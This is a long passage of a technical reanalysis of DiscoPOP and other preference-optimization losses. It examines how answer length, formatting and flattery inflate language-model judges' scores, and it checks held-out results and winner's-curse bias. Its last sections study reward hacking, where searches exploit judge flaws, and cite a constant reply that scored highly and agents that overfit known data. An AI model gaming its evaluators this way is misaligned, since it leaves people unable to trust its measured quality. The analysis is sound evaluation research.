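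Park and colleagues then created R-DPO by adding α(|A| − |B|) to βρ in the DPO loss, where α is a small positive number. If the preferred answer is longer, the extra term lowers the pair's loss, so the pair has less effect on training. They found that R-DPO models with a small β wrote answers about as short as those of DPO models with a large β, and had win rates up to about 20% higher. These R-DPO models had also moved further from the reference, so moving away from it makes longer answers possible but does not force them.

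Later studies support parts of this account. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) varied one term of its loss and found that answer length changed with it. One variant gave better results than SimPO with shorter answers, while the version the paper adopted gave the longest answers of those tested. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) repeated DPO over several rounds and found that neither R-DPO nor a simpler length penalty shortened answers by much.

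Alfano and colleagues tested the loss's shape more directly by varying the margin γ in SimPO. A larger margin makes training push harder on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. They started from Gemma 7B and used the same preference pairs as the DiscoPOP search. Raising γ from 0 to 10 increased the raw win rate from 30.5% to 33.6%, but the length-controlled rate only from 26.1% to 27.1%. This suggests that about two thirds of the raw gain came from length. However, each raw rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain could be noise, and there was no gain on a second data set.

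They also designed a new loss, TA-MPO, which begins by imitating the preferred answers and gradually shifts to separating the pairs. They compared it with DPO on three combinations of starting model and data, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and GPT-4 as the opponent:

| Starting model and data | TA-MPO's raw lead over DPO | Lead after length control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the DiscoPOP search's pairs | 4.7 | −1.9 |
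| Gemma 7B, other pairs | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B, the DiscoPOP search's pairs | 8.8 | 1.1 |

The leads are in percentage points. In the first row, length control turns a win into a defeat, and in the last it removes most of a large lead. This is the clearest example of a new preference loss whose apparent gain depends on length. No judge influenced the search that inspired TA-MPO, so a loss can benefit from a judge's length bias without anyone selecting it for that. Besides the shape of its loss, TA-MPO differs from DPO in several ways, so the shape may not be the cause.

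A preference for a style can grow in a similar way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which learn to score answers from preference pairs. When only one of two answers in the training data contained a list, human labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. In test pairs that differed mainly in this respect, the models chose the answer with the list 89.5% of the time. The human raters in the test also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases, so this may not be a serious error. But with vague or jargon-filled answers, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

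The same study found that language-model judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a loss made its model more flattering, such a judge would probably give that loss a higher score.

*WorldPM* (2025) also found that preference models follow length and markdown more closely than human labels do. The excess shrank with more data and larger models, so it may be larger in the DiscoPOP search, which used a small data set and model. Both studies examined models that score answers. DPO's implicit reward is a similar kind of score, so the effect probably carries over, but neither study measured how it changes the text that a model writes.

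### Length in the DiscoPOP results

If the discovered losses gained their scores through length, their win rates should fall further than DPO's under length control. Lu and colleagues report raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on summaries of Reddit posts, against two opponents each. The entries below are the adjusted rate minus the raw rate, in percentage points:

| Loss | AlpacaEval, against the SFT model | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | Summaries, against human ones | Summaries, against the SFT model |
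|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −15.4 | +1.6 | −5.5 | +0.3 |
| SLiC | −15.4 | +2.5 | −19.6 | +1.1 |
| KTO | −16.1 | +1.0 | −5.1 | −1.2 |
| DBAQL | −17.7 | +0.7 | −6.0 | +2.6 |
| AQL | −15.4 | +2.5 | −13.0 | +4.0 |
| PADLL | −17.0 | +0.8 | −12.4 | +0.3 |
| AQFL | −14.9 | +1.9 | −8.8 | +0.8 |
| CELL | −14.3 | +2.0 | −12.6 | +1.6 |
| DiscoPOP | −14.1 | +1.6 | −5.8 | +1.6 |
| PFL | −12.1 | +2.5 | −10.6 | +0.5 |

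On AlpacaEval, DPO beats the SFT model 78.7% of the time before length control and 63.3% after it. DiscoPOP goes from 79.3% to 65.2%. Since an even match would be 50%, length control removes roughly half of each model's advantage. Some of that half may be real quality, because length control can also remove the benefit of covering more material. Win rates fall by an average of 15.1 points for the discovered losses and 15.6 for the three handwritten ones, so the search does not seem to have favoured losses that depend on length more than the handwritten ones do.

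Against GPT-4, the correction raises every win rate, probably because the trained models write shorter answers than GPT-4 does. The correction lowers the win rates of DBAQL, PADLL and KTO the most against the SFT model and raises them the least against GPT-4. This would make sense if these three models wrote the longest answers of the group.

DBAQL has the best MT-Bench score, but its advantage over the SFT model shrinks from 22.1 points to 4.4. Among the seven discovered losses, a higher MT-Bench score goes with a larger drop against the SFT model (rank correlation 0.96), as one would expect if the fitness score had rewarded length. But the correlation falls to 0.17 when the handwritten losses and Hugging Face's own DPO model are included. KTO, for example, has the worst MT-Bench score and the third-largest drop. With only seven losses and many possible patterns to look for, the 0.96 correlation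 is a reason to measure the answers' lengths, but it doesn't prove that length raised the grades.

The results for summaries are less consistent. PADLL's win rate against human summaries is slightly higher than DPO's before length control (88.5% to 88.3%) and much lower after it (76.1% to 82.8%). DiscoPOP's win rate drops about as little as DPO's. AQL and CELL drop about as much as PADLL, and SLiC, a handwritten loss, drops far more.

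These drops do not follow the shapes of the losses. SLiC's hinge stops pushing at ρ = 20, yet SLiC has the largest drop. CELL is an equal mix of the logistic and exponential losses. On pairs that the model clearly ranks correctly, its push lies between DPO's, which is logistic, and DiscoPOP's, which is almost purely exponential there. If the push on these pairs determined how much a model relies on length, CELL's drop should be between 5.5 and 5.8 points, but it is 12.6. The cause could be CELL's stronger push on wrongly ranked pairs, or chance, since only one model was trained per loss. PFL fits the expected pattern better on AlpacaEval, where it should move its model least and has the smallest drop against the SFT model.

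The comparison with the SFT model's summaries gives another reason to doubt PADLL's drop. If PADLL had won by writing much longer summaries than the other models, length control would probably have lowered its win rate in this comparison too. But the rate barely changes, and PADLL's adjusted rate of 55.6% is the best in that column of the original results. Perhaps all the models, including the SFT model, write longer summaries than people do. It would then be hard to separate the effect of length from the model's general strength in the regression, and the estimates could vary a lot from one loss to the next.

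Other results also suggest that the regression worked poorly on summaries. Two of the adjusted win rates against the SFT model are exactly 50.0%, including AQL's, whose raw rate was 46.0%. The standard errors of the adjusted rates all round to zero, while those of the raw rates are between 1 and 1.6 points. This is probably because Lu and colleagues had no difficulty estimates for these posts and left that term out. Without it, the regression predicts the same probability for every post once the length term is zero, so the predictions have no variation from which to calculate an error.

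Much of the gain over the SFT model on AlpacaEval is associated with answer length, for both old and new losses. DiscoPOP shows no clear sign of relying on length more than DPO does. PADLL may rely on it more in summarization, but the evidence comes from one opponent and a doubtful regression. None of these comparisons controls for formatting, tone or flattery.

### How to test for exploitation

Counting the tokens in each model's answers would settle some of these questions, but Lu and colleagues do not report answer lengths. Their code repository describes training and evaluation scripts and configuration files, but no collection of graded answers. Sakana AI says it released the trained models as well as the losses and the search code, so anyone with suitable hardware could generate new answers and measure their length.

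Measuring answer length would show whether a new loss lengthens answers, but not whether the extra length raised the grade. To test that, an experimenter has to change length or style while keeping the content fixed, then have the judge grade the answers again. The method Bharadwaj and colleagues used for their test pairs would suit this well. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, such as length, then rewrites the result to reverse that change. Because the model has rewritten both versions, a difference in their grades is less likely to come from other changes it makes when rewriting.

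Applied to preference losses, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Train several models with DPO and several with the new loss, using different training seeds, and have them all answer the same questions.
2. Have a language model rewrite every answer to a common length and a plain style without adding or removing content.
3. Have the judge grade the originals and the rewritten answers.
4. Compare the new loss's lead over DPO before and after rewriting.

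If the new loss leads by 0.09 points with the original answers but by 0.02 with the rewritten ones, then 0.07 points of the lead came from length and style. If the lead stayed at 0.09, the new loss would have improved something that rewriting preserves, such as accuracy or coverage. Measuring leads this small would require many training runs and far more than 80 questions.

Human readers would also have to compare some of the originals with their rewritten versions, because a well-placed list can make an answer more useful, and a judge that rewards it is then grading correctly. The loss function exploits the judge only if rewriting lowers the judge's grades by more than it lowers the answers' value to readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human verdicts on each of 100 pairs per feature, which was enough to reveal large disagreements between models and people. Detecting a difference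 of a few hundredths of a grade point would take many more verdicts.

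## What held-out tests of the discovered losses show

Lu and colleagues tested the seven listed losses on three further tasks after the search. DBAQL, the winner on MT-Bench, scored below DPO on the first task. DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench but did well on all three later tasks. The researchers gave it a special name partly because of those later results.

### How independent the tests are

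A held-out evaluation can only expose errors that it does not share with the fitness score. New questions expose a loss that happened to suit the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and a new training run exposes one that was lucky in training. If a loss benefits from GPT-4's biases, it takes a different kind of scorer to reveal this. The tests are listed here from the least to the most independent:

| Test | What differs from the search | What stays the same |
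|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Questions, and the judge compares two answers | Trained models, GPT-4 as judge |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Task, training pairs, training run | Starting model, β, GPT-4 as judge |
| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | Task, training pairs, model, β, and a classifier as scorer | The formula |
| Human ratings | Not done | |

For AlpacaEval, Lu and colleagues apparently used the same trained models as for MT-Bench, so a model that was better because of a lucky training run would have an advantage on both tests. For the summaries, they trained new models on about 8,000 pairs in which people had chosen the better summary, so GPT-4's preferences affected only the judging.

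Nobody rated the answers by hand. Lu and colleagues state in the published paper's checklist that the work involved no research with human subjects.

### Which losses kept their lead

The table lists the losses in order of their MT-Bench scores and gives their length-controlled win rates in per cent. The second DPO model is the official one from Hugging Face.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, against the SFT model | Summaries, against human ones | Summaries, against the SFT model |
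|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4 | 54.4 | 78.7 | 55.1 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 68.9 | 50.0 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.9 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 55.6 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.6 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 50.4 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 12.3 | 57.5 | 73.7 | 51.9 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 81.9 | 55.1 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 10.7 | 56.1 | 69.2 | 44.6 |
| DPO | 7.888 | 12.8 | 63.3 | 82.8 | 54.6 |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 13.2 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 54.1 |
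| DPO (official) | 7.810 | 14.7 | 59.9 | – | – |
| KTO | 7.603 | 13.6 | 62.8 | 80.3 | 50.0 |

All seven discovered losses beat DPO on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, four have a higher win rate than DPO against GPT-4, and three have a higher win rate against the SFT model. These counts are about what one would expect if the seven were no better than DPO on average. On summarization, none has a higher win rate than DPO against human-written summaries, and three have a slightly higher win rate against the SFT model.

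DBAQL's fall is too large to be explained by the choice of AlpacaEval questions. Its length-controlled win rate against the SFT model is the lowest of all eleven models, and its raw win rate is 6.7 points below DPO's, or 3.5 combined standard errors. This is surprising because DBAQL becomes close to DPO early in training. Either its unusual first steps permanently harm the model, or this one training run went badly in a way that did not show up on MT-Bench.

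PADLL, AQFL and DiscoPOP each beat both DPO models in all four AlpacaEval comparisons, with and without length control. On summaries, PADLL and DiscoPOP remain close to DPO, but AQFL loses its advantage. Its raw win rate against the SFT model is 49.6%, so it does no better there than a model without preference training.

The average over all seven losses is the fairest figure for the search as a whole, because the held-out tests played no part in choosing the seven. Against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, that average is 13.3%, compared with 12.8% for DPO. In the other three columns it is below DPO, at 60.4% versus 63.3%, 75.0% versus 82.8%, and 51.8% versus 54.6%. So the average gain over DPO on MT-Bench, about 0.05 points, carried over to only one of the four columns.

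A reader who saw only the chart near the start of the paper would get a better impression. It shows AlpacaEval results against the SFT model for three baselines and four discovered losses. The three discovered losses it leaves out, DBAQL, CELL and PFL, are the ones that did worse than every baseline. (The full table in the paper includes them.)

It was also hard for any loss to stand out on the summaries, because the SFT model was already strong by this judge's standards. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 88% of the time but beat the SFT model's only 54% of the time. Two of the discovered losses, AQL and PFL, made the SFT model worse, with raw win rates against it of 46.0% and 44.1% and standard errors of about 1.5 points.

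### Does a higher MT-Bench score predict a better held-out score?

Among the seven discovered losses, the rank correlations between the MT-Bench score and the length-controlled win rates are:

| Held-out test | Rank correlation with MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | 0.14 |
| AlpacaEval, against the SFT model | −0.25 |
| Summaries, against human ones | 0.04 |
| Summaries, against the SFT model | 0.43 |

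None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. With seven points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval around 0.14 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with either a useless fitness score or a fairly good one.

Selection makes the problem worse, because the seven losses were chosen for their high MT-Bench scores and those scores hardly vary. Their standard deviation is 0.026 points, while the noise in a single score is probably between 0.055 and 0.16. The order of the seven on MT-Bench must be largely chance, and a chance order cannot predict held-out results, even if MT-Bench separates good losses from bad ones across all of the roughly 100 candidates. A fair check would need held-out scores for some of the candidates that did badly, which Lu and colleagues did not publish.

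Including the baselines widens the range of MT-Bench scores a little. Across all eleven models, the correlation between MT-Bench and AlpacaEval results is 0.06 against GPT-4 and −0.05 against the SFT model. KTO is the most informative case. It scored 45 grade points below DPO on MT-Bench, a gap well beyond most estimates of the noise, but on AlpacaEval it is slightly ahead of DPO against GPT-4 and slightly behind against the SFT model. KTO may be weak at something that only MT-Bench tests, such as second turns, or its MT-Bench run may have been unlucky.

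The held-out tests do not agree closely with one another either. The seven losses' ranking on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 has a correlation of 0.86 with their ranking against the SFT model, but both comparisons use the same trained models. The correlation is 0.32 between the ranking against GPT-4 and the ranking on summaries against human-written ones, which uses new models. So if MT-Bench fails to predict the ranking on summaries, AlpacaEval may not do much better. Differences between losses may be too small, or too dependent on the task, for any single test to rank them.

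### The headline gain

The preference-loss paper claims "state-of-the-art performance" in its abstract and supports this in its introduction with DiscoPOP's raw win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, 13.21% compared with 11.23% for DPO. The standard errors are 1.02 and 0.97. If the two measurements are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(1.02² + 0.97²) = 1.41, so the gain of 1.98 points is 1.4 standard errors. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about one time in six if the two models were equally good.

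Both models answered the same instructions, so their results are not fully independent. If both tend to win on the same easy instructions, the difference between them is more certain than this calculation suggests. A correlation of about 0.5 between their results on individual instructions would raise the gain to two standard errors. Calculating this correlation requires the graded answers, but the paper gives only the totals.

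The evidence looks stronger with length control. DiscoPOP's lead against GPT-4 is again about 2.0 points, but the combined standard error falls to 0.94. Its lead against the SFT model is 1.8 points, more than four combined standard errors. Lu and colleagues single out this column as the one where DiscoPOP's advantage over the other top losses is significant.

These smaller error bars are hard to trust because they probably measure how much the regression's predictions vary between instructions and leave out most of the uncertainty in the judge's verdicts. None of the error bars, with or without length control, covers variation between training runs.

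The two DPO models give an idea of the size of that variation. They used the same loss and apparently the same settings, yet their length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 are 12.81% and 14.73%, a difference of 1.9 points. DiscoPOP's rate is 14.78%, which is 0.05 points above the better DPO model. Its lead over the other DPO model is therefore almost the same as the difference between the two.

Against the SFT model, the official DPO model scores 3.5 points lower than the one Lu and colleagues trained, a gap of nearly seven reported standard errors. DiscoPOP scores 1.8 points higher than their DPO model and 5.3 points higher than the official one. The gap between the two DPO models shows that the reported errors are far too small for comparing losses. If a second run of DPO can move the result by 3.5 points, a 1.8-point lead over the better run is weak evidence that a new formula is better.

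### DiscoPOP was chosen partly for its held-out results

A test is no longer held-out once someone uses it to choose a winner. Lu and colleagues ran all seven losses on the additional tests, found that PADLL and DiscoPOP "consistently perform well", and singled out DiscoPOP for its performance and its unconventional shape. If they had used only MT-Bench, they would have picked DBAQL. DiscoPOP's published advantage on AlpacaEval is therefore subject to the winner's curse a second time, though with seven candidates instead of a hundred.

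The size of this bias depends on how much the seven losses really differ. DiscoPOP had the third-highest raw win rate against GPT-4, in a leading group with PADLL and AQFL. If all seven losses were equally good and each win rate had noise of 1.0 point, roughly its reported standard error, the highest rate would be 1.35 points too high on average, and the top three would average 0.8 points too high.

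The losses probably differ, since their seven win rates have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about twice the assumed noise. The shrinkage rule used for the MT-Bench scores lowers DiscoPOP's 13.21% by only 0.35 points. If the training run adds as much variance as the choice of instructions, the correction doubles to 0.7 points. A reasonable estimate of the bias is therefore 0.35 to 0.8 points. Subtracting it would leave 1.2 to 1.6 points of the 2.0-point lead, or about one combined standard error.

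This correction is modest, and Lu and colleagues made it possible by publishing the results of all seven losses on the first two tasks. The paper lacks a final test whose results nobody saw before choosing DiscoPOP. They could have run one by training DiscoPOP and DPO a few more times each and comparing them on new questions.

### Film reviews scored by a classifier

The IMDb test is the only one of the three without a language-model judge. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the continuations. A good loss produces a model with a high reward from the classifier and little drift from its reference model. The researchers measured drift as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the reference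 assign to the trained model's own text.

With β at 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1, DiscoPOP earned a higher reward than DPO with less drift. At 0.5 and 1.0 both methods did worse, but DiscoPOP generally kept the higher reward. It also slightly outperformed SLiC, AQFL and PADLL at 0.05 and 0.1. These results are evidence in DiscoPOP's favour, since GPT-4 bias could not have produced them and the task has little in common with the one used in the search. But the margins are small and the plots have no error bars. Lu and colleagues averaged over ten sets of generated reviews but do not mention training more than one model for each loss and β.

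The plots also leave out the settings at which DiscoPOP did not converge properly, which were β of 0.01 or below and β of 2.5 or above. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model produced invalid numbers instead of text.

The likely cause is the stretch around ρ = 0 where the DiscoPOP loss pushes pairs the wrong way. In the version of the formula used for this test, the width of that stretch is inversely proportional to β:

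| β | Values of ρ where DiscoPOP pushes the wrong way |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 to 7.2 |
| 0.05 | −2.4 to 1.4 |
| 0.1 | −1.2 to 0.7 |
| 2.5 | −0.05 to 0.03 |

With β = 0.05, most pairs leave the stretch on the correct side. With β = 0.01, a pair has to climb from 0 to 7.2 while the loss pushes it down. It can more easily slide to −11.9, where the loss has a local minimum and the model prefers the rejected review. That fits the negative reviews, and Lu and colleagues suggest the same explanation. With β = 2.5, the stretch is very narrow, but the initial push in the wrong direction is 50 times as strong as at 0.05. The researchers suspect that this large gradient caused the collapse and that limiting gradient size might prevent it.

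The search is partly responsible, because it scored every candidate at β = 0.05 and could not penalize a formula that breaks at other values. GPT-4's code also built this value into the loss indirectly, by mixing the two parts of DiscoPOP according to ρ alone, when a standard preference loss should depend on βρ. Lu and colleagues corrected this for the IMDb test by using βρ/0.05, which changes the loss at every β except 0.05. With GPT-4's original code, the stretch where the loss slopes the wrong way would disappear once β exceeds about 0.11. But above β = 1, the exponential part would grow without limit on badly misranked pairs, so the original would probably have failed at high β too, for a different reason.

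DiscoPOP is still useful despite this flaw, because a range from 0.025 to 1 is wide enough for many uses. But anyone who tunes β, as people routinely do with DPO, has to watch for a failure that DPO's convex loss cannot produce in this form.

### Accuracy on unseen pairs

The chat models were also tested without a judge, by measuring their accuracy on unseen preference pairs. DiscoPOP came last, behind DPO, SLiC and PADLL. The labels on those pairs come largely from GPT-4, so the DiscoPOP model matched GPT-4's earlier rankings less often than the other models did, even though its answers scored well with GPT-4 as the judge. This doesn't refute the AlpacaEval scores, because ranking given answers and writing good ones are different skills, but it is evidence against the simple explanation that DiscoPOP learns preferences better than DPO.

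Lu and colleagues propose a more favorable interpretation, that the dip in the loss catches pairs with unreliable labels. They support it with the IMDb training pairs, using a classifier that scores how positive each review is. The average gap between the two reviews' scores was 0.98 for the 1.35% of pairs that ended training in the wrong-way stretch, compared with 3.86 for all pairs. Their table gives a gap of 4.09 for the pairs below the stretch and 1.14 for those above it, but these two rows appear to be swapped, because the overall average equals 3.86 only if they are exchanged.

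With the rows swapped, the 6% of pairs that DiscoPOP left clearly misranked were also close calls, which supports the idea that the pairs it stops correcting are mostly hard ones. But the same pairs are probably also the hardest for DPO, which the analysis doesn't include.

### How much other preference losses differ

Independent tests of DiscoPOP would be more convincing than any reanalysis, but they are hard to find. Alfano and colleagues discuss it as related work. They note that Lu and colleagues optimized the loss directly on the final task, while their own search used a simulated robot and moved to language models afterwards, and they suggest that the two approaches could be combined. Several large comparisons of preference losses do not include DiscoPOP, but they show how much two losses usually differ, and so how plausible a real gain from a new formula would be.

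The most careful comparison comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained the same starting models on the same data with eight losses, tuning each loss separately over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On summaries of Reddit posts, seven losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% and the eighth had 87.2%, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model. With 500 test posts, the top seven rates each have a standard error of a little over one point, so those losses are practically tied.

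Gorbatovski and colleagues divide the losses into pairwise ones, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and pointwise ones, which separately push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. They found that, on general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons in Arena-Hard-Auto when trained with the four pairwise losses and 13.5% to 17.3% with the four pointwise ones. They report no clear separation between the two groups with a 3-billion-parameter model.

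Nearly all of the listed DiscoPOP losses are functions of ρ and therefore pairwise. They vary a feature that seems to matter little, at least once each loss has its best settings. The one clearly pointwise loss in the search's printed log, which has separate margins for the two answers, scored 58 grade points below DPO.

Tuning made a bigger difference than most changes to the loss formula. Adding and tuning a β parameter in ASFT, a pointwise loss, raised the win rate on summaries by 43 points and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 8 points. Lu and colleagues trained every candidate with the settings of an existing DPO recipe, which may have lowered the scores of good losses that needed other settings.

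Each of the eight losses in the Gorbatovski comparison is subject to the winner's curse, because its result is the best of at least 24 settings. The bias should be similar for all eight, so it affects the comparison less than the absolute scores. As a check, Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the results from each loss's three best settings, and with the 8-billion-parameter model every pairwise loss still scored higher than every pointwise one. The instruction tests rely on GPT judges, but the pairwise losses also matched or beat the pointwise ones on mathematics problems with known answers.

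Results on MT-Bench are similar. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tested ten preference losses on four starting models. Average scores range from 8.78 for KTO to 9.18 for one of the paper's own losses, with DPO at 9.05. The models without preference training average 8.13, so even the lowest-scoring loss adds 0.65 points, more than the 0.40 points between the best and worst losses. The ranking of the losses also changes with the starting model. Among the existing losses, ORPO scores best with Mistral 7B and worst with Llama 3 8B. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise found that the strengths of different losses vary with the benchmark and the starting model.

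Other results seem to contradict this. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* reprints a set of AlpacaEval results, mostly from the SimPO paper, in which the losses differ widely:

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| SimPO | 51.9% |
| DPO | 48.2% |
| R-DPO | 48.0% |
| IPO | 46.8% |
| ORPO | 38.1% |
| KTO | 34.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 33.9% |

*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) presents all the methods as sharing the same training and test setup, but the large gaps are between different kinds of method. DPO, R-DPO and IPO, which all use ρ, are within 1.4 points of each other. ORPO and the original SLiC-HF have no reference model and add a fine-tuning term to the loss, and KTO scores the two answers separately. The fine-tuning term may cause part of ORPO's deficit. When Gorbatovski and colleagues removed it and ran fine-tuning as a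 separate stage first, ORPO's length-controlled rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%.

SimPO's lead over DPO is harder to explain away, and *AlphaPO* (2025) reports a further gain from changing the shape of the reward within SimPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval is 3.3 points above SimPO's in two settings and 1.4 points above in a third. On Arena-Hard-Auto, it leads in all three by 0.2 to 1.8 points, though the confidence intervals overlap. These are the best runs of a new method with an additional setting to tune, reported by the people who proposed it, so selection probably explains some of the gain. Still, AlphaPO is ahead in all six comparisons, which suggests that the reward's shape can matter somewhat.

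A new formula could plausibly gain a point or two on AlpacaEval, so DiscoPOP's lead is small enough to be real. But retraining or tuning an existing loss produces differences of about the same size.

### Known and hidden data sets in other searches

Losses found by automated search can transfer to new settings. Before turning to preference losses, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to search for image-classification losses, with accuracy on labelled images as the fitness score. The three best losses also worked with other network designs and with training runs 20 times as long. Accuracy is a more exact score than a judge's average grade, but the new tests used the same collection of images as the search.

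Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a much broader test in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, which shares an author with the DiscoPOP paper. Their system, DiscoGen, generates tasks in which a language-model agent must write part of a learning algorithm, such as its loss or its optimizer. The agent can run experiments on some data sets but is never told which others will be used for the final test. The tasks come from 14 areas of machine learning, which do not include preference losses, and the scores are measurements such as accuracy rather than a judge's grades.

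Goldie and colleagues tested agents built on three open-weight models and compared their algorithms with standard human-written ones. The results are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which only the differences between ratings matter. In tasks where the agent had to write one component, the ratings changed as follows from the known to the hidden data sets:

| Algorithms written by | Known data sets | Hidden data sets | Change |
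|---|---|---|---|
| People (the baselines) | 1111 | 1133 | +22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1019 | 999 | −20 |
| Devstral 2 | 963 | 924 | −39 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 907 | 944 | +37 |

The baselines gain about 29 points relative to the average of the three agents, and their expected share of wins against the best agent rises from 63% to 68%. One would expect this if the agents had partly fitted their algorithms to the known data sets, and Goldie and colleagues see "signs of meta-overfitting". They also found code that only worked with the dimensions of the known data.

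The effect is small and uneven. The confidence intervals of the baselines' two ratings overlap, and one agent gained more than the baselines did. In tasks where the agent had to write every component, the baselines' rating fell from 1443 to 1388, although so many attempts failed that the ratings are very uncertain. Even the best agent was behind the baselines on the known data, so most of its problem was writing good algorithms rather than transferring them.

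Another experiment in the same study is closer to what happened with DBAQL. Goldie and colleagues had a language model improve the agent's instructions over 30 rounds, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 tasks. On new tasks from the same areas, the instructions developed on five tasks had the highest rating on the known data sets (1063) but ranked third of the four on the hidden ones (978). The instructions developed on 30 tasks were almost as good on the known data (1047) and clearly the best on the hidden data (1067). Someone choosing only by the data available during the search would therefore have picked the five-task instructions over the 30-task ones.

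## What more search does to a flawed evaluator

The DiscoPOP search tried about 100 losses, while some newer searches over other kinds of program try thousands of candidates. A judge that is good enough for 100 candidates may not be good enough for 10,000. If the judge's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, a longer search still finds better losses, though the scores exaggerate the gains. But rare, very large errors can stop a longer search from finding better losses, because it is more likely to encounter a loss that the judge scores far too highly.

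### Quality, judge bias and noise

The shrinkage calculations for the winner's curse treated a loss's average score over many runs as its true quality. That average includes the judge's bias, since a judge that overrates long answers does so in every run. A fuller split of the score is

m = g + b + ε

where g is the quality that readers would see, b is the judge's bias for or against the answers that the loss produces, and ε is the noise of a single run. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split judges' scores for single answers in a similar way. They prove that the scores alone cannot separate quality from a bias that all the judges share, because adding any amount to g and subtracting it from b leaves every score unchanged. Separating them takes an outside measure, such as human ratings.

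A bias shared by every loss leaves the ranking unchanged, so only differences in b matter. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, each part's average contribution to a high score is proportional to its variance. A score that is D above average contains

D × Var(g) / [Var(g) + Var(b) + Var(ε)]

of real quality, and the formulas for bias and noise have Var(b) or Var(ε) on top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the version with only quality and noise.

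The scores in the printed log have a standard deviation of 0.18, and noise of 0.10 would make up about 32% of their variance. Nobody has measured how the rest divides between quality and bias. Suppose that a quarter of it is bias. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate would then consist of:

| | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Judge bias | 0.08 | 0.12 |
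| Noise | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Total lead | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The longer search increases every part by about half, so the proportions stay the same. In this model, a biased judge makes the search less efficient and its reports too optimistic, but more search never makes the chosen loss worse.

That result assumes that bias and quality are independent. If they are correlated, the numerator becomes Var(g) + Cov(g, b). This is negative if the judge overrates bad losses strongly enough, and a higher score then indicates a worse loss. This may have happened in the comparison by Feuer and colleagues, where a judge ranked five losses almost in reverse order of their knowledge scores, although knowledge is only one part of quality.

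### Rare, large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error, and keeps only the cases whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is normally distributed and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average quality of the kept cases without limit. If the error has a heavy tail (its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve) and quality has a much lighter one, the average quality eventually falls back to the average for all cases, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error.

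An invented example shows how this could affect a search over losses. Keep the numbers from the table above, and suppose that one loss in 1,000, whatever its quality, happens to exploit a flaw in the judge that adds a full point to its score:

| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Winner's gain in quality without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
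| 1,000 | 63% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.35 | 0.14 |

A search of 100 losses would usually miss the flaw. A search of 1,000 would probably find it, and its winner would score much higher but would on average be a worse loss than the winner of the shorter search. At 10,000, the winner would on average be slightly better than at 1,000, because it is the best of about ten losses that all exploit the flaw.

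MT-Bench scores stop at 10, so they cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score can prevent the worst outcome. But the average candidate in the log scored 7.70, nearly 13 standard deviations below the maximum, so the judge could still overrate a candidate by a full point. A constant reply with no useful content scored 9.55 on the first turn of MT-Bench, so errors of that size do occur.

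Kwa and colleagues tested whether real evaluators have heavy tails by plotting the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring sequences also found little, and using the best sequence in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are mildly reassuring, but they concern reward models that score single answers. Nobody seems to have measured the tail of a judge's bias across preference losses, and a sample of 100 losses would usually contain no example of a one-in-1,000 error.

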